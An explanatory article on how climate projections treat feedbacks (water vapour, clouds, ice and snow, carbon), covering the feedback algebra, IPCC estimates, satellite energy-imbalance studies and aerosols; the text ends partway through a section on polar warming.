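# How climate projections handle unknown feedbacks, and whether missed feedbacks make warming worse than forecast

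## What is a climate feedback, and how does it change a warming forecast?

Climate projections estimate how much Earth will warm over the coming decades and centuries for a given path of greenhouse gas emissions. Scientists make them with computer models of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. Governments use them to decide how fast to cut emissions and what to prepare for.

A climate feedback is a response that warming sets off and that then changes the warming. An amplifying feedback adds to the warming, and a dampening feedback reduces it. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Warming also melts snow and ice, uncovering darker ground or sea, changes clouds, and thaws frozen soil, which gives off carbon. A projection that omits an amplifying feedback will tend to be too low, and one that omits a dampening feedback will tend to be too high. A weather forecast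 can be checked within days, but nobody will know how accurate a projection for 2100 was until 2100, long after people have made decisions based on it.

*Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red* (Roe, 2009), a review of the mathematics of feedbacks, traces the idea of a climate feedback to James Croll, who in 1864 included the interplay of temperature, ice and reflected sunlight in a theory of the ice ages. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius accounted for the effect of extra water vapour when he estimated the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. The engineer Harold Black worked out the formal theory of feedbacks in 1927 while trying to remove distortion from telephone relays.

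### Forcing and the energy imbalance

Earth absorbs energy as sunlight and loses it to space as infrared radiation, or heat. In a steady climate the two roughly match. A forcing is a change in that balance, measured in watts per square metre, caused by something outside the climate's own responses, such as carbon dioxide from burning coal or sunlight-reflecting particles from a volcano. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air cuts the heat escaping to space by about 4 watts per square metre, according to Soden's *Climate Feedbacks* (2006). The planet then warms until it loses as much energy as it absorbs.

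Earth's energy imbalance is the difference between the energy it absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. In its Sixth Assessment Report (2021), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put the imbalance at 0.79 watts per square metre for 2006–2018, compared with 0.57 for the whole period 1971–2018. It has kept growing, and Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) found in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* that it has more than doubled since 1976–1995.

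The line between forcing and feedback depends on what one counts as part of the climate system, and Soden admits that it can be fuzzy. For example, methane leaking from a gas well is a forcing, while the extra methane a wetland emits because it has warmed is a feedback. A molecule from either source traps the same heat, but Forster and colleagues leave the extra wetland methane out of their count of human emissions because it is a feedback.

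### Why a warmer planet sheds more heat

Any object radiates more heat as it warms. For an ideal radiator, the output rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. A warmer Earth therefore sends more heat to space. Climate scientists call this increase the Planck response, and it is the main reason the climate is stable. The IPCC puts it at 3.22 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, with a range of 3.0 to 3.4.

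It also gives the no-feedback warming, which is how much the planet would warm if nothing else changed. To get rid of an extra 4 watts per square metre at 3.22 watts per square metre per degree, the planet must warm by about 1.2 °C. Roe arrives at 1.2 to 1.3 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

Amplifying feedbacks counteract the Planck response. By the IPCC's central estimates, the Planck response sends an extra 3.22 watts per square metre to space for each degree of warming, and the feedbacks together hold back 2.06 of those watts, leaving a net loss of 1.16. Because of this net loss, warming eventually brings incoming and outgoing energy back into balance and stops. Roe describes it as a common misconception that an amplifying feedback must cause runaway warming. For that to happen, the feedbacks would have to cancel the whole Planck response, which would make them more than 50% stronger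 than the IPCC's central estimate.

The IPCC writes all this as one equation:

energy imbalance = forcing + (feedback parameter × warming)

The feedback parameter is the net figure, −1.16 watts per square metre per degree, and the minus sign marks it as a loss. (Sign conventions vary in the literature, and some older papers swap the names of the quantities too.)

### Adding up the rounds

Suppose that a doubling of carbon dioxide brings 1.2 °C of warming by itself, and that every degree of warming, whatever caused it, sets off responses that bring another 0.6 °C. The first 1.2 °C then leads to 0.72 °C more. That 0.72 °C has the same effect as any other warming, so it leads to a further 0.43 °C, which leads to 0.26 °C, and so on:

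1.2 + 0.72 + 0.43 + 0.26 + … = 3.0 °C

The rounds shrink, so the sum settles. Call the 0.6 the feedback factor, f. The series is the no-feedback warming multiplied by (1 + f + f² + f³ + …), and for any f between 0 and 1 that bracket adds up to 1/(1 − f). Hence:

total warming = no-feedback warming / (1 − f)

With the numbers above, the total warming is 1.2 / (1 − 0.6) = 3.0 °C. Feedbacks contribute 1.8 °C of that, or 60%, because f is also the share of the total warming that comes from feedbacks. Dividing the process into rounds is only a way to do the accounting, since the rounds overlap in the real climate. The same formula covers dampening feedbacks, for which f is negative and the total is below 1.2 °C. If f reaches 1, the rounds stop shrinking and the formula has no answer. Even then, Roe points out, warming could not grow forever, because some other physical process would eventually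 have to bring a new balance.

Dividing a feedback's strength in watts by the Planck response gives f. The table lists f for the IPCC's central estimates. Its last column shows the formula's result for each feedback acting alone, starting from 1.2 °C.

| Response to warming | Strength (watts per square metre per °C) | Feedback factor | Total warming if it acted alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water vapour and lapse rate | +1.30 | 0.40 | 2.01 °C |
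| Clouds | +0.42 | 0.13 | 1.38 °C |
| Snow and sea ice (surface reflectivity) | +0.35 | 0.11 | 1.35 °C |
| Vegetation, methane, airborne particles and other chemistry | −0.01 | 0.00 | 1.20 °C |
| All together | +2.06 | 0.64 | 3.33 °C |

The lapse rate is the rate at which air cools with height. In the tropics the upper air warms more than the surface and so radiates more heat away, which dampens the warming. Models in which this effect is strong also tend to have a strong water-vapour feedback, so researchers usually report the two as one number. The entry for vegetation and chemistry is near zero because two larger groups of effects nearly cancel, and the IPCC has low confidence in it. The entry also excludes methane from permafrost (ground that stays frozen all year), on the grounds that the carbon stored there would eventually run out.

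The feedback factors in the table can be added together, but the combined feedbacks cause more warming than the sum of their separate effects. Taken one at a time, the feedbacks add about 1.1 °C to the original 1.2 °C, for a total of roughly 2.3 °C. Acting together, they bring the total to 3.3 °C. The extra degree arises because each feedback also responds to the warming caused by the others. Water vapour, for example, responds to the warming from lost snow as well as from carbon dioxide, and snow loss responds to the warming from water vapour. Roe gives a starker example, in which one feedback alone would multiply warming by 1.5 and another alone would multiply it by 2. Adding the extra warming from each to the original suggests 2.5 times the original warming, but the two together multiply it by 6.

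Percentages also mislead in the other direction. Roe shows that a feedback that amplifies warming by 80% and one that dampens it by 80% would together leave only 22% of the original warming, rather than cancelling out. This is because dampening warming by 80% takes a feedback factor of −4, while amplifying it by 80% takes only 0.44.

For anyone worried about missing feedbacks this is the part of the algebra to hold on to. A small overlooked feedback with a factor of 0.05 would add just 0.06 °C to a planet with no other feedbacks. On a planet where f is already 0.6 it adds 0.43 °C, about seven times as much. (A dampening feedback of the same size would take off 0.33 °C, so errors in f do not have symmetrical effects on warming.)

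All of this treats f as a constant, which is an approximation. Roe and Baker, in *Why is climate sensitivity so unpredictable?* (2007), estimated that nonlinearity in the Planck response and the water-vapour feedback has a slight stabilising effect, lowering f by about 0.01 for 3 °C of warming. Based on later evidence, the IPCC concluded with medium confidence that the climate instead becomes more sensitive as it warms, mainly because the water-vapour and cloud feedbacks strengthen.

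### Fast and slow feedbacks

Two standard measures describe how much a climate, or a model of one, warms in response to carbon dioxide. Climate sensitivity is the long-run global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, with ice sheets and the carbon cycle held fixed. The transient response is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year for 70 years. It is smaller because the oceans are still absorbing heat at that point. The real oceans are also still absorbing heat, so some further warming would occur even if forcing stopped increasing. With a feedback parameter of −1.16 watts per square metre per °C, an energy imbalance of 0.79 watts per square metre would take roughly another 0.7 °C of warming to close.

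Strong feedbacks also slow the approach to balance. If the planet loses little extra heat per degree of warming, it takes longer to shed a given excess. In the simplest case Roe's review describes, the response time grows by the same factor as the warming, so f = 0.6 multiplies both by 2.5. Where heat spreads into the deep ocean by diffusion, the response time grows with the square of that factor, or about sixfold. A very sensitive planet and a moderately sensitive one will therefore differ less in their first decades of warming than they do in the end, which is another reason projections are hard to check early.

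Feedbacks act at different speeds. Water vapour, clouds and snow cover adjust within days to a few years, fast enough for researchers to measure them against year-to-year climate variations. Forests and permafrost take decades to centuries to respond. Ice sheets take centuries to millennia, and their effect on warming probably reverses over that time. The IPCC judges that over several centuries meltwater is likely to reduce surface warming slightly by altering ocean circulation, while over several millennia the loss of bright ice very likely adds to warming. Earth system sensitivity is the long-run warming from doubled carbon dioxide when slow responses such as ice sheets and vegetation are included.

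A forecast for 2100 depends mostly on fast feedbacks, and so do the measurements scientists can test it against. Slow feedbacks have barely started, so the last few decades of observations are only of limited help in finding errors in how models represent them.

### Where the uncertainty in a projection comes from

Feedbacks are one of several reasons why projections for the same year differ. *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) split the spread of results from 15 global climate models and three emissions scenarios into three sources. The first is future emissions, because nobody knows how much greenhouse gas people will emit. The second is natural variability, the fluctuations in climate that occur without any forcing, which can mask or even reverse a warming trend for a decade or so. The third is model uncertainty. Given the same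 forcing, different models warm by different amounts, in large part because their feedbacks differ.

How much each source contributes to the uncertainty depends on how far ahead the forecast extends. For the next decade, natural variability made up 40–60% of the uncertainty about temperature in most regions. The choice of scenario mattered very little for the first 30 years or so. By the fourth decade, disagreement between models was the largest source almost everywhere, and at high latitudes it accounted for more than 70% of the variance (a measure of spread). By the ninth decade, the choice of scenario was the largest source across much of the globe, though differences between models still mattered more near the poles. Relative to the expected warming, the uncertainty in global projections was smallest about 40 years ahead.

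The spread between the 15 models can show differences in how strongly their clouds respond, but not the effect of a process missing from all of them. Such omissions are part of what modellers call structural uncertainty, which concerns the processes and equations a model should contain rather than the numbers put into them. Hawkins and Sutton noted that their estimate neglected carbon-cycle feedbacks, and accepted that including these and modelling ice sheets better might change the balance between model and scenario uncertainty for the more distant decades.

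### Runs on concentrations and runs on emissions

Whether a carbon feedback can affect projected warming depends on how the modellers set up the run. In a concentration-driven run, they give the model a fixed carbon dioxide concentration for each year. If the model's permafrost thaws and releases ten billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, the concentration stays at its fixed value, so the temperature does not respond. The release instead affects a separate calculation of what the IPCC calls compatible emissions, the amount people could have emitted while still matching the fixed concentrations. That amount falls by ten billion tonnes.

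In an emissions-driven run, modellers supply the amount people emit, and the model calculates how much the land and oceans absorb. The ten billion tonnes from the permafrost then enter the air, where some of them stay and warm the planet further. This requires a model with a carbon cycle, called an Earth system model, and the carbon cycle must include permafrost, because an emissions-driven run still leaves out any process that isn't in the model's code.

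Climate sensitivity and the transient response both measure warming for a given change in carbon dioxide concentration, so neither includes the effect of carbon dioxide released by warming soils or forests. A model with the right climate sensitivity can still project too little warming from a given path of human emissions if it underestimates this release.

Most of the well-known projections come from concentration-driven runs. For the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), modelling centres around the world run the same experiments so that others can compare the results. Its earlier rounds relied mainly on prescribed concentrations. In *The need for carbon-emissions-driven climate projections in CMIP7*, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) grant that this was practical, because climate modellers and the economists who write emissions scenarios could work in parallel. But they argue that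 it left out a dominant source of uncertainty about whether the world can meet the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty that aims to hold warming well below 2 °C. Governments set targets for emissions, and a concentration-driven run skips the step from emissions to concentrations, where the carbon feedbacks act.

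## How do climate models represent clouds, and why do they disagree?

Clouds cool Earth by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping heat. Which effect is larger depends largely on the cloud's height, because a cloud radiates heat to space from its top, and higher tops are colder, so they emit less. The thick, low clouds over cool subtropical oceans have a strong net cooling effect. They reflect a lot of sunlight, and their tops are not much colder than the sea, so they barely reduce the heat leaving the planet. Thin cirrus clouds ten kilometres up warm the planet, because they let most sunlight through but send far less heat to space than the warm surface below would. Over the warm western Pacific, where storms build tall, thick clouds, the two effects roughly cancel, according to the IPCC.

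Warming shifts this balance. The IPCC's central estimate of the cloud feedback is only a third of that for water vapour and lapse rate, but the cloud feedback varies far more between models. Even without the most extreme tenth of CMIP6 models, it ranges from −0.08 to +1.1 watts per square metre per °C, nearly four times the spread for water vapour and lapse rate.

The IPCC estimates that the cloud feedback likely lies between 0.12 and 0.72. With every other feedback at its central estimate, the low end gives a climate sensitivity of 2.7 °C and the high end gives 4.6 °C.

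### Clouds smaller than a grid cell

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into cells, typically tens of kilometres wide or more, and calculates one temperature, one humidity and one wind for each. A fair-weather cumulus cloud may be only a few hundred metres across, and the eddies of air that feed it are smaller, so the model can't simulate the cloud directly. Modellers instead use a parameterization, a simplified formula that estimates the combined effect of all the clouds in a cell from the cell's average conditions.

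A block of air the size of a model cell can contain cloud even when its average relative humidity is only 90%. Water vapour condenses at about 100%, but humidity varies within the block, and some of the damper patches would be cloudy. A simple parameterization might therefore start forming cloud at an average humidity of 80% and increase the cover until the cell is fully overcast at 100%. Other formulas set how much of the cloud is ice, how fast it rains out, and how much dry air mixes in from above.

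Nobody knows the best values for many of the numbers in these formulas, so modellers adjust them until the simulated climate resembles today's. Several combinations of values can achieve this resemblance yet produce different responses to warming. The IPCC attributes part of the spread in cloud feedbacks to the choice of parameterization and to how it interacts with other processes too small for the grid to resolve.

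Finer grids help, but they need so much computing power that they are usually limited to small areas or short periods. Researchers have learned a lot about low clouds over the ocean from large-eddy simulations, which directly calculate the larger turbulent motions inside a cloud. Detailed simulations of tropical storms are less conclusive because they still rely on parameterizations for turbulence and for the formation of droplets and ice.

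Coarse grids can also cause models to misrepresent past weather. In March 2022, parts of Antarctica were as much as 40 °C warmer than normal. In *Clouds not properly accounted for* (2026), the German science news service idw reports Sergi González-Herrero's finding that clouds and water vapour caused about 60% of the temperature rise around one research station. Standard climate models underestimate that effect, and González-Herrero attributes the error to their coarse resolution.

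### The main cloud feedbacks

The IPCC estimated the feedback from each type of cloud separately, combining theory, satellite observations, detailed simulations and global models, and then added up the results. It did not simply average the global models' cloud feedbacks because the models share some errors. The table gives its estimates in watts per square metre per °C, with one standard deviation after the ±. Positive feedbacks amplify warming.

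| Cloud response | IPCC estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| High clouds rise | +0.22 ± 0.12 | High |
| Low clouds over subtropical oceans shrink | +0.20 ± 0.16 | High |
| Mid-latitude ocean clouds shrink | +0.09 ± 0.10 | Medium |
| Clouds over land shrink | +0.08 ± 0.08 | Low |
| Arctic clouds change | +0.01 ± 0.05 | Low |
| Clouds outside the tropics change in opacity, partly as ice turns to liquid | −0.03 ± 0.05 | Medium |
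| Tropical anvil clouds change in area | −0.15 ± 0.20 | Low |
| All clouds | +0.42 (likely 0.12 to 0.72) | High |

**High clouds rise.** Theory predicts that as the climate warms, the tops of tropical storm clouds will stay at nearly the same temperature by rising to where the air is still that cold. The surface then radiates more heat but the cloud tops do not, so the clouds trap more heat. Satellite observations and detailed simulations mostly show high clouds rising. The IPCC's previous major report, in 2013, put this feedback at 0.5. The newer figure is less than half that, because researchers found that the older estimates included some of the effect of disappearing low clouds.

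**Low clouds shrink over warm oceans.** Sheets of low cloud form over cool subtropical seas beneath a layer of warm air that acts as a lid. A warmer sea makes the cloud tops draw in more dry air from above, which thins the cloud. Warming also strengthens the lid, which helps preserve the cloud. Models balance these two effects differently, and for years this was the largest source of disagreement between them.

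Researchers got around the models by measuring how real cloud cover varies with sea temperature and with the strength of the lid, from season to season and year to year. They then applied those relationships to the changes in temperature and lid strength that models project. This gave a feedback of 0.14 to 0.36. Large-eddy simulations gave up to 2.5 in the places where the sheets form, or about 0.2 once spread over the whole globe. In 2013 the IPCC had not committed itself even to the sign of this feedback. (Whether whole sheets could break up at very high levels of carbon dioxide is a separate question, which comes up later.)

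Several later studies, including one by Vogel and colleagues in 2022, found that the small, scattered clouds of the trade-wind regions respond only weakly to warming. That would somewhat lower the estimate of the total feedback from low clouds.

Clouds over the Southern Ocean contain both ice crystals and supercooled water, which is liquid below its normal freezing point. As the air warms, droplets replace some of the ice. The droplets are smaller and far more numerous than the crystals, so the cloud reflects more sunlight. This dampens warming, but only while there is ice left to convert. Other changes in cloud water also affect how opaque these clouds are, and the IPCC estimates that the combined global effect of all these changes is close to zero.

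Tropical thunderstorms spread out at the top into broad sheets called anvils. As the upper air becomes more stable in a warmer climate, less air should flow out of the storms, and the anvils should cover less of the sky. More heat would then escape to space, an effect researchers compare to the iris of an eye opening. Critics attacked the methods of the study that first proposed this effect, but satellite data and detailed simulations have since supported the idea that anvils shrink.

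The size of the effect on warming is much less clear, because a smaller anvil also lets in more sunlight. The IPCC used satellite data to estimate the extra heat that escapes as thick anvils shrink at 0.24, partly offset by the extra sunlight and by an increase in thin cirrus. Its final estimate is −0.15, with an uncertainty larger than the estimate. That uncertainty accounts for about 40% of the variance in the total for all clouds.

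The iris is the best-known candidate for a missed feedback that would make forecasts too high. The IPCC, citing Mauritsen and Stevens (2015) among others, found that the CMIP5 models considerably misrepresented the heat side of this feedback, and it lists anvil clouds among the errors that remain in newer models. Dropping this feedback's −0.15 from the IPCC's sum would raise the climate sensitivity from 3.4 to 3.9 °C.

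More recent work has weakened the case for a strong iris. *Greater climate sensitivity implied by anvil cloud thinning* (Sokol, Wall and Hartmann, 2024) accounted for changes in the thickness of anvils as well as their area, and found no support for a substantial dampening effect. An earlier version of the paper estimated that thinning anvils amplify warming, and that this adds 0.3 °C to the climate sensitivity in an assessment that had assumed substantial dampening.

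The IPCC puts the chance that clouds overall will dampen warming at less than 10%. That would require an extremely large effect from shrinking anvils or from brightening Southern Ocean clouds, and the IPCC found no evidence of an effect that large from either. Its total agrees with a direct estimate of 0.54 ± 0.7 from satellite measurements in 2000–2010, but that estimate is so uncertain that the two were very likely to agree.

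### Why newer models warm more

CMIP6 models have a higher average climate sensitivity than CMIP5 models, and some exceed 5 °C. The IPCC, drawing on Zelinka et al. (2020), attributes the increase mainly to clouds. The average cloud feedback grew by about 20%, from 0.41 to 0.49, while the other physical feedbacks hardly changed.

Much of this came from fixing a known error. Many CMIP5 models put too much ice and too little supercooled water in their Southern Ocean clouds. As the simulated climate warmed, the excess ice turned into bright liquid cloud, so the models exaggerated how much clouds dampen warming. Some modelling groups corrected the mix for CMIP6, and the dampening shrank. In some of the corrected models, clouds over other mid-latitude and polar oceans also lost water as the climate warmed, which amplified the warming.

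The newer models' higher sensitivity is not necessarily more accurate, because correcting one error can expose another that it used to offset. These models still have trouble simulating subtropical low clouds and anvils. The IPCC's estimate of the cloud feedback, 0.42, is closer to the older models' average, and the IPCC did not take the most sensitive models at face value.

Other corrections have lowered expected warming. One is the smaller estimate for rising high clouds. Another concerns the mid-latitude storm belts, which have moved towards the poles since the 1980s. Researchers once expected the storms' clouds to move with them to where there is less sunlight to reflect, which would amplify warming. Later observations showed that changes in high and low clouds largely cancel out, and the IPCC now says the proposed mechanism does not work in practice.

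### The pattern effect

Clouds respond to where the ocean warms as well as to how much it warms. Climate scientists call this the pattern effect, and the tropical Pacific provides an example.

Air rises over the warm western Pacific and sinks over the cooler east. When the west warms, rising air carries the heat upwards and spreads it across the tropics. The warmer upper air radiates more heat to space. It also strengthens the cap of warm air above the eastern Pacific's low clouds, which spread and reflect more sunlight. When the east warms instead, the heat stays near the surface and weakens this cap, so the low clouds shrink. The same rise in global temperature can cause very different changes in the energy Earth gains and loses, depending on where the ocean warms.

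From about 1980, the western Pacific warmed strongly while the east cooled. Low cloud increased over the eastern tropical Pacific, which slowed global warming. The IPCC expects the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean to catch up in the long run, and warming in those regions is much less effective at releasing heat to space.

To measure the difference, researchers ran six atmosphere models with the sea temperatures observed since 1870 and compared the results with the same models' responses to quadrupled carbon dioxide. In all six, the planet shed more heat per degree of warming under the observed pattern, by an average of 0.6 watts per square metre. Lewis and Mauritsen (2021) found a smaller effect using different sea temperature data and two other models. The IPCC estimates the effect at 0.5 ± 0.5 watts per square metre per degree.

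A difference of 0.5 can make an estimate of climate sensitivity based only on the historical record much too low. If the long-run feedback parameter is −1.16, the IPCC's central estimate, climate sensitivity is 3.4 °C. But if the historical pattern made the parameter −1.66, an estimate from the record would be only 2.4 °C. The IPCC has high confidence that the feedback will become less negative as the long-run pattern emerges, but low confidence that this will happen before 2100.

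The feedback that stabilizes the climate may already have started to weaken. In *Recent Weakening of the Global Radiative Feedback*, Van Loon, Rugenstein and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on climate simulations to estimate the planet's heat loss using maps of surface temperature, then applied it to seven reconstructions of real temperatures up to 2025. For 30-year periods ending around 2010 to 2014, the feedback parameter was about −3, close to the Planck response alone, which means the other feedbacks almost cancelled out. It has since weakened to about −2, and simulations with an atmosphere model run to 2022 show the same shift. Warming in the subtropical northeast Pacific was an important cause, and removing the influence of El Niño made little difference. A value of −2 still implies a much more stable climate than the IPCC expects in the long run.

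The exact numbers are less certain than the direction. The last stage of the network's training used atmosphere simulations that hold greenhouse gases and air pollution at pre-industrial levels while sea temperatures change. *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) compared this kind of run with full climate simulations and found that leaving out the forcing from changing gases and pollution substantially biases the estimate. Including the forcing improved the estimates on average, but they might still be biased.

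### What satellites show about the energy imbalance

Since 2000, a set of NASA satellite instruments called CERES has measured the sunlight Earth reflects and the heat it gives off. Their raw measurements of the energy imbalance are off by several watts per square metre, so researchers adjust them to match the heat building up in the oceans. The instruments are very stable, however, so they detect changes well.

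*Observational Assessment of Changes in Earth's Energy Imbalance Since 2000* found that the imbalance doubled, from 0.5 watts per square metre in the first decade of the century to 1.0 in the most recent one. Earth absorbed 0.9 watts more sunlight and gave off 0.4 watts more heat. A warmer planet is expected to give off more heat. The extra sunlight drove the imbalance up, and the main suspected causes are clouds, melting ice and snow, and cleaner air.

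Natural fluctuations are unlikely to explain all of the upward trend in Earth's energy imbalance. Raghuraman, Paynter and Ramaswamy (2021), in *Anthropogenic forcing and response yield observed positive trend in Earth's energy imbalance*, used climate simulations to estimate a chance of under 1% that such fluctuations alone caused the trend up to 2020. The trend for 2001–2025 is 0.44 watts per square metre per decade, far above any in the pre-industrial reconstruction in *Top-of-atmosphere radiation over the last millennium reconstructed from proxies* (2025). In climate simulations of the last millennium, though, about 3% of 25-year periods had trends at least that large.

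Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, tested 37 CMIP6 models, with climate sensitivities from 1.9 to 5.6 °C, against the satellite record for 2001–2023. The trend in the energy imbalance did not distinguish the models by sensitivity, because different changes in absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat can produce the same net trend. Both change little in a model with low sensitivity, but in a more sensitive one both can grow a lot and partly offset each other.

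Looking at sunlight and heat separately gave a much clearer result. Every model with a sensitivity below 2.5 °C produced changes in both that were far too weak. The unusual pattern of ocean warming did not explain the failure. One low-sensitivity model, NorESM2, came closer to the satellite record when given the observed sea temperatures, but still fell well short. Falling air pollution could explain the mismatch only if its effect had been at least 50% larger than estimated.

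The test constrains the upper end of sensitivity much less. Results varied widely among models with sensitivities of 4 °C or more, though none showed the very weak changes typical of the least sensitive models. More worryingly, absorbed sunlight rose more per degree of warming in the satellite record than in any of the 37 models.

Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, examined the size and trend of the imbalance in 239 runs of 30 models. Many models create or lose energy through flaws in their code, some by several watts per square metre, so the researchers first subtracted each model's imbalance under pre-industrial conditions. For 2001–2025, 13 models matched the observed average imbalance, 15 were too low and two were too high. Only 10 matched the trend over that period, and only eight matched it over 1985–2025.

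They also found that more sensitive models tend to have a larger imbalance today, as expected if they shed less heat per degree of warming. The observed imbalance fits best with a sensitivity of 3 to 5 °C. They call this range moderate, but its lower end is the IPCC's best estimate of 3 °C. I would not rely on this result too heavily, because the models tended to overestimate the imbalance early in the record and underestimate it later, and they match the average partly because those errors offset each other.

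Most models still don't reproduce all of the recent growth in the imbalance. Bimpiri and colleagues suspected that the simulations contained too much volcanic haze after 2014, but found signs of this in only a handful of models. They cannot tell whether the remaining gap comes from forcing, feedbacks or natural variability. Because the models get the imbalance's average size right, the researchers lean towards natural variability or wrongly applied forcing rather than a climate that is more sensitive than the models. The cool eastern Pacific held the imbalance down in the early 2000s and its later warming let the imbalance rise, which fits that interpretation.

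### Cleaner air or changing clouds?

Burning coal and oil releases aerosols, tiny airborne particles that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and making clouds brighter. As countries clean up their air, that cooling fades and Earth absorbs more sunlight. From space, this looks much like an amplifying cloud feedback. But cleaner air is a forcing whose effect stops growing once the pollution is gone, while a cloud feedback continues for as long as the planet warms.

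Several of the researchers who reported the low-sensitivity result had earlier tried to separate the two using atmosphere models and observed sea temperatures for 2001–2019. With realistic aerosol emissions, the simulated imbalance grew by an average of 0.38 watts per square metre per decade, compared with 0.47 in the satellite data. When they held aerosol emissions at their 2000 level, it grew by 0.18. This suggests that cleaner air accounts for roughly half of the simulated trend.

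Park and Soden (2025), in *Negligible contribution from aerosols to recent trends in Earth's energy imbalance*, used observations instead and reached the opposite conclusion. They agree that pollution fell in the Northern Hemisphere, but they found that wildfires and volcanoes added a comparable amount of aerosol in the Southern Hemisphere, leaving almost no net effect. In a University of Miami news release, Soden said this meant looking more closely at clouds and natural variability.

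The disagreement is largely about the Southern Hemisphere. The atmosphere models used average fire emissions from 2015 onwards, so they could not capture any later growth in smoke, and they did not include the increase in aerosols that one satellite record shows over the southern oceans. Both gaps support Park and Soden's criticism. But satellite records disagree about aerosols in that region, and Park and Soden had to infer the effect on clouds from indirect measures of aerosol.

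Others still see a substantial role for aerosols. Yuan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Aerosol Effective Radiative Forcing Accelerates Earth's Energy Imbalance In Recent Decades*, argue that aerosols added to the growth in Earth's energy imbalance, alongside greenhouse gases and cloud feedback. Van Loon and colleagues also suspect standard estimates understate how fast total forcing has grown over the past two decades. In a 2026 conference abstract, *Aerosols, Clouds and Recent Trends in Earths Energy Imbalance*, Soden and Park themselves wrote that scientists believe falling aerosols are a key contributor, and described a new attempt to measure their share.

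If aerosols did contribute little, the low-sensitivity models are even harder to reconcile with the satellite data, because cleaner air no longer explains part of the extra sunlight. Some of the gap between the other models and the satellites might then come from an amplifying cloud feedback that those models underestimate. It might also come from a temporary effect of the Pacific pattern, and 25 years of data have not been enough to distinguish the two.

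## How do climate models represent melting ice and snow?

Snow and ice reflect most sunlight, while open sea and bare ground absorb most of it. When warming melts snow or ice, the darker surface beneath absorbs more heat, which causes more warming and melting. Scientists call this the ice-albedo feedback, after albedo, the share of sunlight a surface reflects.

Scientists agree that the feedback from melting ice and snow amplifies warming. The feedbacks chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report, *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, estimates its strength at 0.35 watts per square metre per °C, slightly less than that of clouds. Its very likely range, 0.10 to 0.60, is about half as wide as the range for clouds, −0.10 to 0.94. With every other feedback held at its central estimate, varying the ice and snow feedback across its likely range (0.25 to 0.45) gives a climate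 sensitivity of 3.1 to 3.7 °C. Doing the same for clouds gives 2.7 to 4.6 °C.

Air and clouds reflect and absorb much of the incoming sunlight before it reaches the surface, which the IPCC estimates cuts the effect of a change in surface albedo by about two-thirds. According to *A Cloudier Picture of Ice-Albedo Feedback in CMIP6 Models*, the Arctic feedback would be substantially larger without the region's near-constant cloud. The size of this reduction is uncertain. Two studies based on observations put the contribution of Arctic sea ice to the global feedback at 0.31, and a third put it at 0.16, largely because the studies treated clouds differently.

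If clouds thickened wherever ice disappeared, they could reflect some of the sunlight that the ice used to reflect. Satellite measurements show little sign of this in summer, when it would matter most. In autumn, open water produces more cloud, but by then there is little sunlight to reflect, and the cloud mainly traps heat near the surface.

### What a model calculates

For snow on land, a model tracks how much water the snowpack holds, then uses a formula to estimate how much of each grid cell the snow covers, as Roesch (2006) describes. The same amount of water could be a thin layer over the whole cell or deep drifts with bare ground between them. Trees also hide the snow beneath them, and northern forests are among the places where models disagree most. Snow also darkens with age. Its grains change faster in warmer conditions, and melting concentrates soot and dust near the surface.

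Climate models calculate how thick sea ice is and how much of each grid cell it covers as it freezes, melts and drifts. Thickness matters because thin ice can melt through in a single summer. It varies a lot within a cell, which older models mostly ignored. In summer, meltwater also collects in ponds that are darker than the surrounding ice. Some models simulate these ponds, while others make the ice less reflective as it nears its melting point. Losing the snow on top of surviving ice may contribute as much to the feedback as losing the ice itself.

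Modellers can measure the feedback's effect by running a climate model with and without it, as Hall (2004) did. In the version without the feedback, the model's sunlight calculations used a fixed albedo for each time of year. Snow and ice could still melt, but melting no longer changed how much sunlight the surface absorbed.

### Testing models against the spring thaw

As northern snow retreats each spring, the darker land absorbs more sunlight and warms further. Hall and Qu (2006), in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, used this yearly cycle to test 17 models. For each model, they divided the change in the albedo of northern land between April and May by the change in temperature. They calculated the same ratio for the model's warming between the 20th and 22nd centuries.

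The long-term ratio differed by a factor of three between models, and the spring ratio accounted for 92% of the variance. The two ratios were also about the same size. If a model's land darkens too little per degree of warming each spring, it will therefore also darken too little per degree over the next two centuries.

Satellites can measure the spring ratio. Three models came very close to the measured value, three had too strong a feedback, and eleven had one that was significantly too weak. The satellite data also contain errors, but the weakest models would be right only if the data overstated the spring darkening by a factor of two. Hall and Qu suspected that some models started with deep snow that reflected too little sunlight, an error that would be easy to correct.

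This is direct evidence that most models of that generation underestimated an amplifying feedback, but the effect on global warming was small. Hall later noted in a presentation that differences in the snow feedback are not particularly important for climate sensitivity, though they account for much of the disagreement about how much northern land will warm. In the next generation of models, CMIP5, the bias had also disappeared from the average. Keeping only the eight models that matched the observations halved the spread but left the average snow feedback unchanged, at 0.08.

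Researchers call this kind of relationship an emergent constraint, meaning that across many models, something measurable today predicts something nobody can measure yet. Such relationships can be accidents of one set of models, so it helps to test them on new ones. Thackeray, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6*, found that the snow relationship was as strong as before and that a similar one for sea ice was slightly weaker. But the models' spring feedbacks still differed about as much as before. Many models had improved, especially for sea ice, but a few that simulated snow cover, albedo or ice thickness very poorly kept the spread wide.

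### Why models disagree about polar warming

Ice and snow affect where the planet warms more than how much it warms on average. Hu, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *A less cloudy picture of the inter-model spread*, compared 25 CMIP5 models under a high-emissions scenario. They estimated how much each process contributed to the warming at each latitude, then looked for patterns in how the models differed.

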